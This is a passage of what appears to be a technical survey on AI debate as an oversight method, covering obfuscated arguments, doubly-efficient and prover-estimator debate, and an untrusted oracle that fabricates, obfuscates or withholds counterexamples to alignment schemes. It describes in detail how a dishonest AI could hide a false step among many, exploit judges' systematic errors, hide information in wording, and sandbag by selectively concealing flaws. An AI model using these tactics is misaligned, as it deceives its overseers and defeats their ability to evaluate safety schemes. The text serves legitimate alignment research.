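In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often create this situation deliberately. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying. They gave three worked examples, about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of questions with a wrong answer at the top, supported by answers to two or more sub-questions, which are supported by further answers, and so on. The tree has a flaw if an answer doesn't follow from the ones beneath it, or if one of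 the dishonest answers is obviously worse than the honest answer to the same question. At the early branches, Barnes and Christiano couldn't tell which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without reading every node.

These are worked examples that don't give a failure rate. Nobody counted how often the tactic won debates, or gave the trees to independent physicists to see how many would find the flaw. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried, the answer was "not systematically". Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that the team hadn't robustly shown the effect by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments, "eyeballed them", and concluded that a person could get good at writing them with practice.

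Later work tends to state the finding more firmly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, say that obfuscation emerged naturally in the earlier experiments and is likely to appear in some settings. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls it the primary failure mode of debate as an approximation to unlimited human judgement. Both cite the 2020 work. The physics cases are good evidence that obfuscated arguments exist outside mathematics, but they tell us little about how often a debater could produce one on demand.

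### Hiding one false step among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough that anyone who wrongly accepts it can use it to support the answer. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both statements in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

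A version in formal logic shows why the error is so hard to find. Let $F$ be the false claim, and let $A$ be some statement that neither debater can settle and that both consider 50% likely. The dishonest debater asserts

$$(1)\;\; A \qquad\qquad (2)\;\; A \Rightarrow F.$$

In logic, "$P \Rightarrow Q$" is false only when $P$ is true and $Q$ is false. If $A$ is true, claim (2) is false, and if $A$ is false, claim (1) is. One of them must be wrong, but picking it out would require knowing whether $A$ is true. The debater then takes two more undecided statements, $B$ and $C$, and defends (1) with

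$$(1.1)\;\; B \Rightarrow A \qquad\qquad (1.2)\;\; (B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$$

and (2) with

$$(2.1)\;\; C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F) \qquad\qquad (2.2)\;\; \big(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)\big) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F).$$

Exactly one of these four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the one.

| If $A$ is | and | the only false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| false | $B$ is true | (1.1) |
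| false | $B$ is false | (1.2) |
| true | $C$ is true | (2.1) |
| true | $C$ is false | (2.2) |

Every further round doubles the number of claims, but exactly one is still false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and both debaters can honestly say that each claim is 99.9% likely to be true. An honest debater who guesses which half to dispute in each round has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim.

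The oracle that wrote the argument doesn't know where the error is either. Researchers who questioned it, or who could read its thoughts, might learn that it didn't believe the conclusion, but they wouldn't learn which step was wrong.

A judge would probably ask how $A$ and $B$ relate to the question, so nobody could use the logical version as it stands. The physics trees are an attempt to do the same thing with relevant claims.

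### The factoring example

Barnes and Christiano also illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes. Finding those primes is extremely hard, but fast tests can show that a number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, without finding any of them. Suppose the debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any such factors.

1. The honest debater runs a test, which finds that the number is composite. To show that the test is reliable, the debater offers a proof in two parts: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test identifies composite numbers correctly.
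2. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above $X$. If both claims were true, it would have no prime factors at all. The debater chooses $X$ so that the two claims seem about equally likely to be false.
3. The honest debater knows that at least one of the claims is false but can't say which. Someone who always knew which half contained a factor could halve the range again and again, and would find the factor after about a thousand steps. Always knowing which claim to dispute is therefore as hard as factoring the number.
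4. The dishonest debater splits each range further. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a formal treatment from 2024, describes the result as a long list of intervals, each supposedly free of factors. At most two of these claims are false, and the honest side can do no better than check them all.
5. The dishonest debater can also copy the honest debater's complaint, and say that there must be a mistake somewhere in the proof about the test but that it is too hard to find.

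The example needs a small repair because one of the two primes is smaller than the square root of RSA-2048 and the other is larger. A debater who knows this can safely dispute one of the two claims wherever $X$ lies. If the claims cover only numbers up to the square root, where the smaller prime must be, the debater again cannot tell which claim to dispute.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring the number. The opponent's failure to find a mistake would then be evidence that the proof is right, while the honest debater's failure to name a factor wouldn't be evidence that the number has none. Barnes told Filan that the proof wouldn't be very long in this case. A commenter asked why the judge couldn't check all of it, and if the proof is short, there seems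 to be no reason the judge couldn't. A judge could also learn to distrust any argument that rests on a famously hard problem.

The physics cases are harder to dismiss because they have no such giveaway. The dishonest arguments consist of ordinary claims about forces and volumes, and the honest arguments are long too. One honest tree already had more than 20 nodes by the time a single branch reached a statement simple enough to judge. Honest experts can also miss errors in an argument even after a long search. Barnes and Christiano mention wrong proofs that mathematicians believed for years. An early version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on this problem had an error in its main theorem that three of its authors found and fixed.

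### What the judge sees

Two situations look alike to the judge. In the first, an honest debater gives a long, correct argument in which a single mistake would ruin the conclusion, and a dishonest opponent insists that it contains a mistake but can't say where. In the second, a dishonest debater gives a long argument that does contain a mistake, and the honest opponent makes the same complaint. In both, one debater says that an error is too unlikely to worry about, and the other says that it is likely enough to reject the argument. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the first case and almost certainly correct in the second.

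Checking steps at random can tell them apart only if there are many errors. If $f$ of an argument's $N$ steps are false and a judge checks $m$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false step is roughly

$$1-\left(1-\frac{f}{N}\right)^{m}.$$

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it, and would have to check 500 to have an even chance. If 100 steps are false, a judge who checks 50 has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one.

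This calculation assumes that the judge never misjudges a step. If the judge wrongly rejected one true step in a hundred, 50 checks of a perfectly correct argument would produce at least one rejection 39.5% of the time. For an argument with one false step in 1,000, the figure would be 42.5%, even if the judge always recognised the false step on seeing it. The judge could therefore learn almost nothing from a rejection about which kind of argument the step came from. A similar problem arose in the physics debates. Barnes and Christiano found that, in the honest trees, judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single statement to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

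They conclude that debate can support only two kinds of argument. One is short enough that the debaters could find a single flaw. The other can survive a few flaws, so it fails only if it has many, in which case random checks would probably find one. An argument from 1,000 separate observations might be like this, if the conclusion would still hold with 50 of them wrong. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

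### What limited debaters can establish

Obfuscated arguments take away much of what debate seemed to offer in complexity theory. Suppose an argument splits in two at each level. After 20 levels it has about a million statements at the bottom, but a debater who knows where the error is can lead the judge to it in 20 choices, without the judge reading the rest. Debate therefore appeared able to settle questions whose full arguments no person could read.

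The PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues relies on this. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The ability to question copies of the opponent extended the result to NEXP. A "yes" answer to a problem in NEXP has a proof that a computer can check, but the proof may be exponentially long, so making the problem slightly larger can double the length of the proof.

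Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, points out that the honest side in the original framework must be able to simulate an AI for an exponential number of steps. Barnes and Christiano never expected real AIs to have such power. They had hoped that an AI could often use its own representation of a problem to work out which branch to follow, even when the argument in human language was far too long to go through. They now call this hope overly optimistic.

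Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters can do only what a computer can do quickly, people can trust only conclusions in MA, which stands for Merlin-Arthur. MA contains problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof that Merlin can supply and Arthur can check quickly. Arthur can make random choices while checking, with a small risk of error. Complexity theorists generally suspect that MA is no bigger than NP, and Irving and colleagues note that a judge can handle NP without any debate.

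Debate could still save people a lot of work within MA, since a rival AI can read a long proof and point the judge to a bad step. But somebody has to be able to write the whole proof down. Experts are often right to be 90% sure of something even when they can't give a layperson an explicit argument for it in a reasonable time, because they rely on concepts and experience that the layperson lacks. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same problem for AIs. If an AI reached a conclusion in 1,000 steps and each took 1,000 human-readable steps to justify, the full argument would have a million steps.

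Barnes gave Filan an example of knowledge that fits the method especially badly. An AI may trust a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In principle, it could defend the rule by claiming one success rate for the first half of the training data and another for the second, and inviting its opponent to dispute one of them. But an efficient AI would not have recorded how the rule did on every example, so neither debater could say which claim was wrong.

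### Objections and replies

A commenter on the 2020 post suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but the reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend. An experienced physicist might feel that an approach makes a problem needlessly messy, but have no argument for that beyond having solved many problems. Barnes told Filan something similar. She might notice that an argument in mechanics looked fishy, since arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. So an obfuscated argument can look suspicious to an expert and still succeed if the expert can't explain why to the judge.

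Another commenter proposed that both debaters start by writing out their full arguments in language the judge understands. Each could then quote short passages from the other's text and point out contradictions or unsupported statements. The reply called this a good suggestion, close to how debate would probably work in practice. But the debate would take about as long as writing out the full argument, which limits it to MA. This may be less of a drawback for alignment schemes than it sounds, because other researchers can later examine an argument that is written out in full.

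Shah (2021), in *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, was unsure whether the problem would matter in practice and thought that existing techniques for making AI systems robust might deal with it. In 2024 a commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggested that obfuscated arguments might be possible only in special circumstances that people could learn to recognise, because they have to spread the chance of error thinly over many steps. That is easy with factors of a number but may often be difficult. The reply distinguished factoring from weaker cases, such as a request for the best solution to some problem, where extra work would turn up a better answer, so an opponent with more computing power than the first debater usually wins. With factoring, there is nothing to find until the factor itself appears. Nobody had shown that cases like factoring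 always have a recognisable structure, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still lists changing debate to avoid obfuscated arguments as an area of active research.

### Obfuscation for and against a counterexample

An oracle could use an obfuscated argument to discredit a sound alignment scheme. Suppose it reports that a training method will produce a deceptive AI, and supports this with 1,024 statements about how training shapes the AI's goals. Reviewers check 50 of them and find nothing wrong. A second AI knows from many similar cases that the method works, but it can't find the false statement. Under the debate rules that Barnes and colleagues used in 2019, an argument counts as correct if the opponent can't point to a flaw in it, so the researchers would drop the scheme.

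A scheme with a short proof is much less vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. A reviewer who has done the short calculation for the 10,000 vault inspections can reject a forty-page derivation of the opposite without finding its mistake, just as Barnes could reject the argument about the pipes. The oracle also has less room to mislead if it must describe a specific situation that people can reproduce in an experiment. It has the most room when the alleged failure involves an AI too large to build as a test, because then the claim that the AI would misbehave rests entirely on argument.

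The oracle could also obfuscate to defend a flawed scheme when researchers ask its opinion of a real counterexample found by a person or another AI. The human simulator counterexample is open to this kind of rebuttal because there is no witness for the claim that training would produce a human simulator. An oracle trying to get the scheme adopted could write a thousand-step argument that training always favours the honest reporter. If the critics couldn't say which step was wrong, their counterexample would look refuted.

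If a genuine counterexample is long, the oracle can dismiss it without an argument. It can claim that the counterexample contains an error that is too hard to find. An honest reviewer might have to say the same about a counterexample that really is flawed.

A harder case arises when the honest side knows that a scheme must fail somewhere but can't describe the failure. Barnes and colleagues give an abstract version, in which two debaters disagree about whether any string of zeros and ones has a certain property. The honest debater has an argument that such a string must exist but doesn't know which string it is. The dishonest debater divides all possible strings into groups and claims that no group contains one. For an alignment scheme, the strings would be the situations the AI might face, and the property would be that the AI behaves badly in that situation. The oracle could divide these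 situations into groups and claim that the scheme is safe in each one. To object, the honest debater would have to name a group that contains a failure, which it can't do.

This has the same form as the claims about the factors of RSA-2048, but a judge couldn't simply ban it, because an honest and careful safety argument for a scheme would also go through the possible situations one group at a time.

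Researchers could let a long argument that nobody has refuted count against a scheme but never in its favour. The oracle could then no longer use such an argument to defend a flawed scheme, but it could again use one to block a sound scheme.

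## Debate rules designed to withstand obfuscation

An obfuscated argument wins a debate because the honest side has to name the false step and can't. Researchers have tried two changes to the rules. One makes the debaters write out every step in a form that people could judge, so that the honest side can find the error. The other lets the honest side say how likely each step is to be false, without having to find the false one.

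### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, which deals with questions that people could settle themselves if they had enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a researcher asking whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to collect the published studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine their results statistically. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes human judgement, so the plan could require hundreds of expert opinions.

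An AI could predict what the experts would say, but the researcher would have no reason to trust its predictions. The debate tests them in three steps:

1. One AI carries out the plan and writes down every step, including its prediction wherever the plan calls for a human judgement.
2. A second AI points to one step that it claims is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a human expert at most one question. If the step is right, the first AI wins. Otherwise the second AI wins.

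Experts don't always agree with each other, and the same expert may answer a question differently if asked again. One version of debate allows for this by having the first AI predict how likely an expert is to say yes. The two AIs then use a joint coin flip to turn that probability into an answer. If the second AI disputes the probability, the judge asks experts the question several times to check whether the prediction was close.

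For a plan that takes $T$ steps and needs $S$ units of memory, the basic theorem gives these limits:

- the honest AI needs about $T\log T$ steps of computation,
- the judge needs about $S\log T$ steps, and
- the number of questions to human experts is a constant that doesn't grow with the plan.

The honest AI wins within these limits even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. When the experts' answers vary, the honest AI wins only with high probability, but researchers can make a loss as unlikely as they want by repeating the debate and taking the majority result.

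Obfuscation doesn't work here because a person could judge each step and both AIs can predict that judgment. The honest AI can check every step and find the false one, even in an argument with a thousand steps, which may be too many for a human reviewer.

The drawback is that somebody has to write the thousand steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later compared this to asking a programmer to document how and why every piece of a program works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. The version a person could follow may be much longer than the AI's reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the worry that no such version exists. Human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, and computer scientists commonly assume that any reasonable machine can simulate any other with only a polynomial slowdown. That assumption implies that a human-checkable version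 always exists, but it could be too long to be useful. For example, if its length grows with the cube of the length of the AI's reasoning, 1,000 steps become a billion.

The debaters could save work by writing out the AI's short version first and expanding only the disputed step. In the earlier case where 1,000 steps expand into a million, they would write only 2,000. But the short version may contain claims that neither AI can settle, and then the honest side again doesn't know which one to dispute. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a remedy in which the second AI gives the first a related problem with a planted solution. For example, if an AI claims to know that certain ranges contain no factors, its opponent could give it a number built from factors the opponent chose and ask it to find them. The remedy works only for some kinds of problem.

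Doubly-efficient debate would expose some of the fabricated counterexamples described earlier. If a forty-page derivation confuses one vault inspection with 10,000, a second AI can read all of it and point to the faulty step, which a person can then judge. Debate would help much less with the claim that training a large model will produce a human simulator, because nobody knows how to write out the full argument for or against that claim.

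### Asking how likely each step is to be false

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and revised in July 2026, keeps the short argument and changes what the opponent has to do. An AI called the prover makes a claim and splits it into smaller ones. Another AI, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. The debate runs like this:

1. The prover answers a question yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
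2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into $q$ subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A trusted random process marks each subclaim true or false according to those probabilities. The marks determine whether the claim holds.
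5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the new claim.
6. After $d$ rounds of splitting, the remaining claim is small enough for a human to judge.

Let $p$ be the estimator's probability for the current claim. Let $a$ be $1$ if the prover called it too low, $-1$ if too high, and $0$ if about right. Let $v$ be $1$ if the claim holds and $0$ if it doesn't, going by the random marks in the earlier rounds and by the human's verdict in the last. The prover then receives

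$$w\cdot a\cdot(v-p),$$

where $w$ is a weight that grows from round to round, and the estimator loses the same amount. If the estimator says 30%, the prover says that this is too low, and the claim holds, the prover gains $0.7w$. If the claim fails, the prover loses $0.3w$. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability, so it does better with an answer that the estimator finds likely.

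In the earlier rounds, the rewards test whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other. An estimator that assigns a low probability to a claim but treats every subclaim as certain will lose reward to a prover that detects the inconsistency. Only the last round compares the estimator's probabilities with a human's judgment.

### One false subclaim among a hundred

Suppose an oracle acts as the prover and defends a fabricated counterexample with 100 subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither AI knows which.

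The estimator can predict that the counterexample is certainly false and that exactly one of its 100 subclaims is false, with each equally likely to be the one. Every random draw then marks one subclaim false, so the counterexample fails, as predicted. If the estimator instead treated the subclaims as independent, each with a 1% chance of being false, all 100 would come out true in about 37% of draws, and the prover could exploit the inconsistency.

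The prover now has to pick a subclaim and say in which direction 99% is wrong. If it says "too low" and a human judges the subclaim next, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case. On average it gains

$$0.99\times 0.01-0.01\times 0.99=0.$$

Saying "too high" also scores zero on average. Splitting the subclaim into 100 smaller ones doesn't help, because the estimator's typical error then falls from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. The estimator therefore wins even though it couldn't refute the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues liken the estimator to a code reviewer who can't find the bug in a tangled program but can tell there probably is one, and asks for tests.

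This works because the prover has no more information than the estimator. Suppose instead that the false report rests on two subclaims and the oracle can tell which one is true. The estimator gives each a 50% chance. The oracle picks the true one, claims the estimate is too low, and gains 0.5 every time. The protocol's guarantee doesn't cover an oracle with much more information than the opposing model.

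### Stability

An estimator could use the same tactic against a sound argument. If a true claim depends on all of 100 true subclaims, a dishonest estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 1% chance of being the false one. It then denies the true claim outright, but its probability for any subclaim the prover picks is off by only 0.01. The honest prover gains 0.01, which is hard to distinguish from the average of zero that a prover gets for an obfuscated argument.

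The protocol can therefore reward only stable arguments, in which small changes in the subclaims' probabilities change the claim's probability only a little. An argument has stability parameter $\rho$ if an error of at most $\epsilon$ in each subclaim's probability always leads to an error of at most $\rho\epsilon$ in the claim's probability.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a conclusion that follows from a majority of drug studies, where $\rho=4$. This value would arise if, for example, 60 of 90 studies found that a drug works. The majority would disappear only if at least 15 of those 60 were wrong. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, an average of three of the 60 are wrong, so the chance that 15 or more are wrong is at most 20%, or four times 5%, however the errors are correlated.

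| How the claim depends on its subclaims | $\rho$ | If each subclaim is off by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| It needs all 100 of them | 100 | The claim can be off by 100% |
| It needs a majority, and 60 of 90 are true | 4 | The claim can be off by 4% |
| It needs any one of ten, and all ten are true | 1 | The claim can be off by 1% |

The July 2026 revision corrected an error in the definition of stability. The old definition required $\rho$ to be less than 1, so that errors shrank from the subclaims to the claim. It considered only small errors in the probability of each subclaim given the answers to earlier subclaims. This excludes an estimator that assigns a 5% chance to all the drug studies being wrong together. Each study's overall probability is then off by only 5%, but the conclusion's is too, because a majority vote can't reduce an error that all the studies share. The revised proof uses the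 overall probabilities and allows $\rho$ to exceed 1.

It also makes the payments grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round. With $\rho=4$ and two rounds of splitting, the weights are 1/64 for the opening reward, then 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Suppose a dishonest estimator gives a true claim a probability of 20%, an error of 0.8. This lowers the honest prover's opening reward by $0.8/64=0.0125$. To stay consistent, the estimator has to be off by at least 0.2 on some subclaim, and then by at least 0.05 on some part of that subclaim. At each split, the honest prover picks the part with the largest error. If the estimator keeps lying until the human's verdict, it loses 0.05. If it starts telling the truth earlier, it loses $0.2/4$ or $0.8/16$, depending on the round. Both equal 0.05, so the estimator loses more than it gains by lying, wherever the lie is exposed.

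Other work suggests that this protocol isn't the only one that needs stability. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able AIs, one of which tells the truth, and they design ways for a person to check a single untrusted AI instead. One of their methods works if changing a small fraction of the human judgements used in the computation wouldn't change the result. If the result would stay the same after changing one judgement in a hundred, the person needs on the order of a hundred spot checks, however long the computation. They also cite a proof that no single-AI method can work with so few checks for every computation, because when a result depends on every judgement, the person has to check them all. Doubly-efficient debate avoids that limit only if the second AI can find the bad step and point it out.

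### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee has two halves. Completeness protects an honest prover. Suppose that the prover knows the answer to every subclaim it raises and that its arguments have stability parameter $\rho$, with each condition failing on at most a share $\gamma$ of questions. Then on at least $1-2\gamma$ of questions its expected payoff, against any estimator whatever, is at least

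$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}.$$

Soundness limits a dishonest prover. For every prover there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to at most

$$\frac{\text{share of questions the prover answers correctly}}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta.$$

Researchers can make the allowance $\eta$ as small as they like if they can use a larger estimator. With $\rho=4$ and two rounds of splitting, a prover that always answers correctly can expect at least 0.0156, while one that is right 70% of the time gets at most 0.0109 plus $\eta$. Soundness doesn't require stability, so a prover can't exceed the limit by offering delicate arguments full of questions that nobody can answer.

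Researchers can now accept stable long arguments without reading them in full. They could already protect themselves from obfuscated arguments by ignoring every long argument, but this also excluded the stable ones.

How large the estimator has to be depends heavily on the number of subclaims. The proof gives an upper bound of order

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2},$$

where $n$ is the length of the question and each unit of computation may include consulting the prover. The exponential factor arises because the estimator has to represent a probability for each of the $2^q$ combinations of true and false answers. Every additional subclaim multiplies $2^{3q}$ by eight, and for ten subclaims it is about a billion. An argument with ten subclaims per split and two rounds of splitting has only 100 parts at the bottom, so checking all of them would be far cheaper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues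 treat $q$ as fixed and claim a saving only for much longer arguments. Deeper debates have a cost too. With $\rho=4$, each additional round makes the honest prover's payoff four times smaller, so $\eta$ has to shrink by the same factor and the bound grows about sixteenfold. A trained model might manage with much less, since these are worst-case bounds.

The proof also doesn't provide the estimator, and shows only that a suitable one of limited size exists. It describes a procedure that starts from uniform guesses and adjusts them wherever the prover could distinguish them from the true answers. Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires those answers.

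The guarantee also applies only on average. If the estimator always plays its best reply to the prover and both conditions hold on all but 1% of questions, a prover that has settled on its best strategy answers at most about 5% of questions wrongly. Researchers can tell from a low average payoff that training has failed, but the payoff from a single debate depends partly on chance, so it doesn't show which side was right about a particular scheme. An oracle that lied about one scheme in a thousand would lower its expected payoff in the example by only about 1/64,000, and the proof can't rule out such lies unless $\eta$ is smaller than that. If only a few schemes matter, the oracle would lie about those. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for each question separately. It requires a full written argument, but may be worth using when a single report could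 decide whether to adopt a scheme.

### An attempt to train it

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate. Guan and Hou used one copy of Llama 3.2, a small open model with a billion parameters, as the prover and another as the estimator. The two models debated multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Larger language models stood in for the human judge and voted on the final claims. The estimator was trained after every round of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's answers, and the prover was trained after every fifth round to earn more reward.

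Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the error in its probabilities kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly below zero, and it behaved much like the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the prover offered subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level.

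Guan and Hou conclude that the right incentives don't guarantee that models will learn the right behaviour, and that this failure is structural rather than a result of small scale. Their evidence that it is structural is weak. They also list model size among the likely causes, and the theorem's conditions can't hold if the prover can't write relevant subclaims. They acknowledge that their results don't refute the framework. Their debates were short and had no planted flaws, so they didn't test whether the protocol stops obfuscation, and no published experiment seems to have done so. Their attempt does show that finding a good estimator is a separate problem, which the theorem doesn't solve.

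### Where a dishonest prover could still get through

An honest prover can make an argument more stable by giving several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and letting the majority decide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this can work for a wide class of problems, but warn that the protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent, so someone has to establish that by other means.

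An untrusted oracle could exploit this gap by supporting a false counterexample with 50 experiments in which a small reporter passes the vault test and later fails. If all 50 use a simulation with the same mistake, they amount to one piece of evidence, but a vote would count them as 50. The debate could correctly conclude that most of the experiments showed a failure, and the researchers would still drop a sound scheme.

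The prover can also exploit the human judge's mistakes, because the last round treats the human's verdict as the truth. If people tend to accept any claim that an AI will seek power, for example, the prover can split its argument so that the debate ends on such a claim. The estimator could predict the mistake and match it, but its probability would then be inconsistent with the ones it gave for related claims, and the prover could take advantage of that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list protection against systematic human errors as an open problem. They also mention that a debater might hide information in the wording of its subclaims.

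### Who has to prove what

The protocol rejects false claims, but it also rejects true claims whose only arguments are unstable. The consequences for an alignment scheme depend on which claim the prover defends. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't discuss counterexamples, so what follows is an inference from their theorem.

| The prover claims that | The claim is false | True, with a stable argument | True, with only unstable arguments |
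|---|---|---|---|
| the scheme is safe | Rejected, and the flawed scheme stays out of use | Accepted, and researchers can adopt the scheme | Rejected, and researchers lose a sound scheme |
| the counterexample is valid | Rejected, and the sound scheme survives | Accepted, and researchers drop the flawed scheme | Rejected, and the flawed scheme stays under consideration |

If the prover has to show that a scheme is safe, rejection is the cautious result. This requirement also counters an oracle that divides all possible situations into groups and claims that the scheme is safe in each. The claim holds only if every group is safe, so with 1,000 groups $\rho$ is 1,000, and an estimator can deny the claim by giving each group a small chance of containing the failure, without naming the group that does. But the estimator can deny an honest safety argument that uses the same groups in the same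 way, so perhaps few sound schemes would pass.

If the prover has to show that a counterexample is valid, the same caution favours the scheme. An oracle can then no longer block a sound scheme by backing a fabricated counterexample with an obfuscated argument. But a real counterexample can also fail if it depends on a long chain of reasoning about how training shapes a model, because the estimator can assign a little doubt to each step. The researchers would then keep a flawed scheme, and they would make matters worse if they took the failed report as evidence that the scheme is safe.

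A report needs all four parts of a counterexample to hold, so $\rho$ is 4 at the top level, the same as for the drug studies. That isn't an obstacle by itself, but problems arise at lower levels, usually in the argument that the AI would behave badly, unless an experiment can replace much of that argument.

Researchers can also judge whether a scheme is safe separately from whether a counterexample works. They could adopt a scheme only if a prover has won the argument that it is safe, and let a failed counterexample settle only that one report. An unstable argument would then count against adopting the scheme. Good schemes will therefore be delayed until there are better arguments for them, and if the untrusted oracle is the only prover available, it can prolong the delay by arguing badly.

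When the question is only whether a scheme is flawed, a prover that has found several real failures can claim that at least one of them is valid. With ten counterexamples, this claim has $\rho=1$ if all ten are valid, so small doubts about each no longer add up. Asking an oracle for ten separate failures is therefore better than asking for one long account, provided that the failures don't all depend on the same assumption about how training works.

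## Withheld counterexamples: sandbagging, silence and selective disclosure

Debate rules test the claims an AI makes, so they have nothing to test when an oracle searches for a counterexample and reports finding none. A withheld counterexample is a real one that the oracle knows, or could find, but doesn't report. Withholding is a form of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. An oracle can sandbag by searching badly, or by searching well and not reporting the result.

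### Four reasons for finding nothing

Suppose researchers ask an oracle for a counterexample to a scheme for training the vault's reporter, and it answers "no flaw found". It could have any of four reasons:

1. The scheme has no flaw.
2. The oracle couldn't find the flaw. It may never have thought of the human simulator, for instance.
3. The oracle couldn't put the flaw into words. It may have learned that schemes of this kind tend to fail, without being able to describe a situation in which this one does.
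4. The oracle chose not to say.

More computing power can help with a flaw the oracle couldn't find, and a simple yes-or-no question may bring out a suspicion it can't put into words. Neither helps if the oracle is hiding what it knows, and researchers see the same answer in all four cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, describes the same difficulty in AI safety research generally, where it would be hard to tell from a model's actions alone whether poor work was deliberate or due to a lack of ability. A model's written reasoning can help settle this, but the card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning revealed about theirs.

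### How much silence is worth

In the earlier example with invented numbers, half of all schemes are flawed, and an honest oracle finds a real flaw 80% of the time. If it reports nothing, the chance that the scheme is flawed falls from 50% to 17%. Now suppose that there is a probability $h$ that the oracle hides every flaw, and that otherwise it is honest. It never invents flaws, so it is always silent about a sound scheme. The chance that it is silent about a flawed one is

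$$m = 1-0.8\,(1-h),$$

and the chance that a scheme is flawed, given silence, is

$$\frac{m}{1+m}.$$

| Chance that the oracle hides every flaw | Chance of silence about a flawed scheme | Chance that the scheme is flawed after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 28% | 22% |
| 30% | 44% | 31% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

If the oracle certainly hides every flaw, its silence carries no information, because it would be silent about any scheme.

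If the oracle hides each flaw it finds with 30% probability, it is silent about 72 schemes in 100 on average. Of these, 50 are sound, 10 have a flaw it missed, and 12 have a flaw it found and hid. A more capable oracle would reduce only the 10 missed flaws. Even if it found every flaw, a scheme it was silent about would still have a 23% chance of being flawed, compared with 17% for an honest oracle that misses one flaw in five. Once an oracle searches fairly well, researchers may therefore gain more from evidence about its honesty than from improving its search.

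If a dishonest oracle would also invent flaws, an oracle's silence can be evidence that a scheme is flawed. Suppose a dishonest oracle reports a false flaw in every sound scheme and hides every real one. If there is a 30% chance that the oracle is dishonest, the chance of a flaw after silence is 39%. If the chance of dishonesty is above 44%, silence makes a flaw more likely than it was before the question.

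An oracle that withholds every counterexample will eventually look suspicious. An honest oracle reports no counterexample for about 60% of schemes, so it will be silent on five schemes in a row only 8% of the time. Researchers who initially thought there was a 30% chance that the oracle was withholding everything should raise that to 85% after five silences. But an oracle that hides only one flaw, to get people to adopt a particular scheme, leaves no such pattern.

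### Recognising a flaw and stating it

Some silence comes from an inability to explain. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared how well a language model can tell that an answer is flawed with how well it can say what the flaw is. They trained each model to do both, so a difference between the two couldn't arise because one model knew more than another. On their main task, which was to summarise one aspect of a text, the comparison worked like this:

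1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. To measure recognition, the model rates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the one with the better rating.
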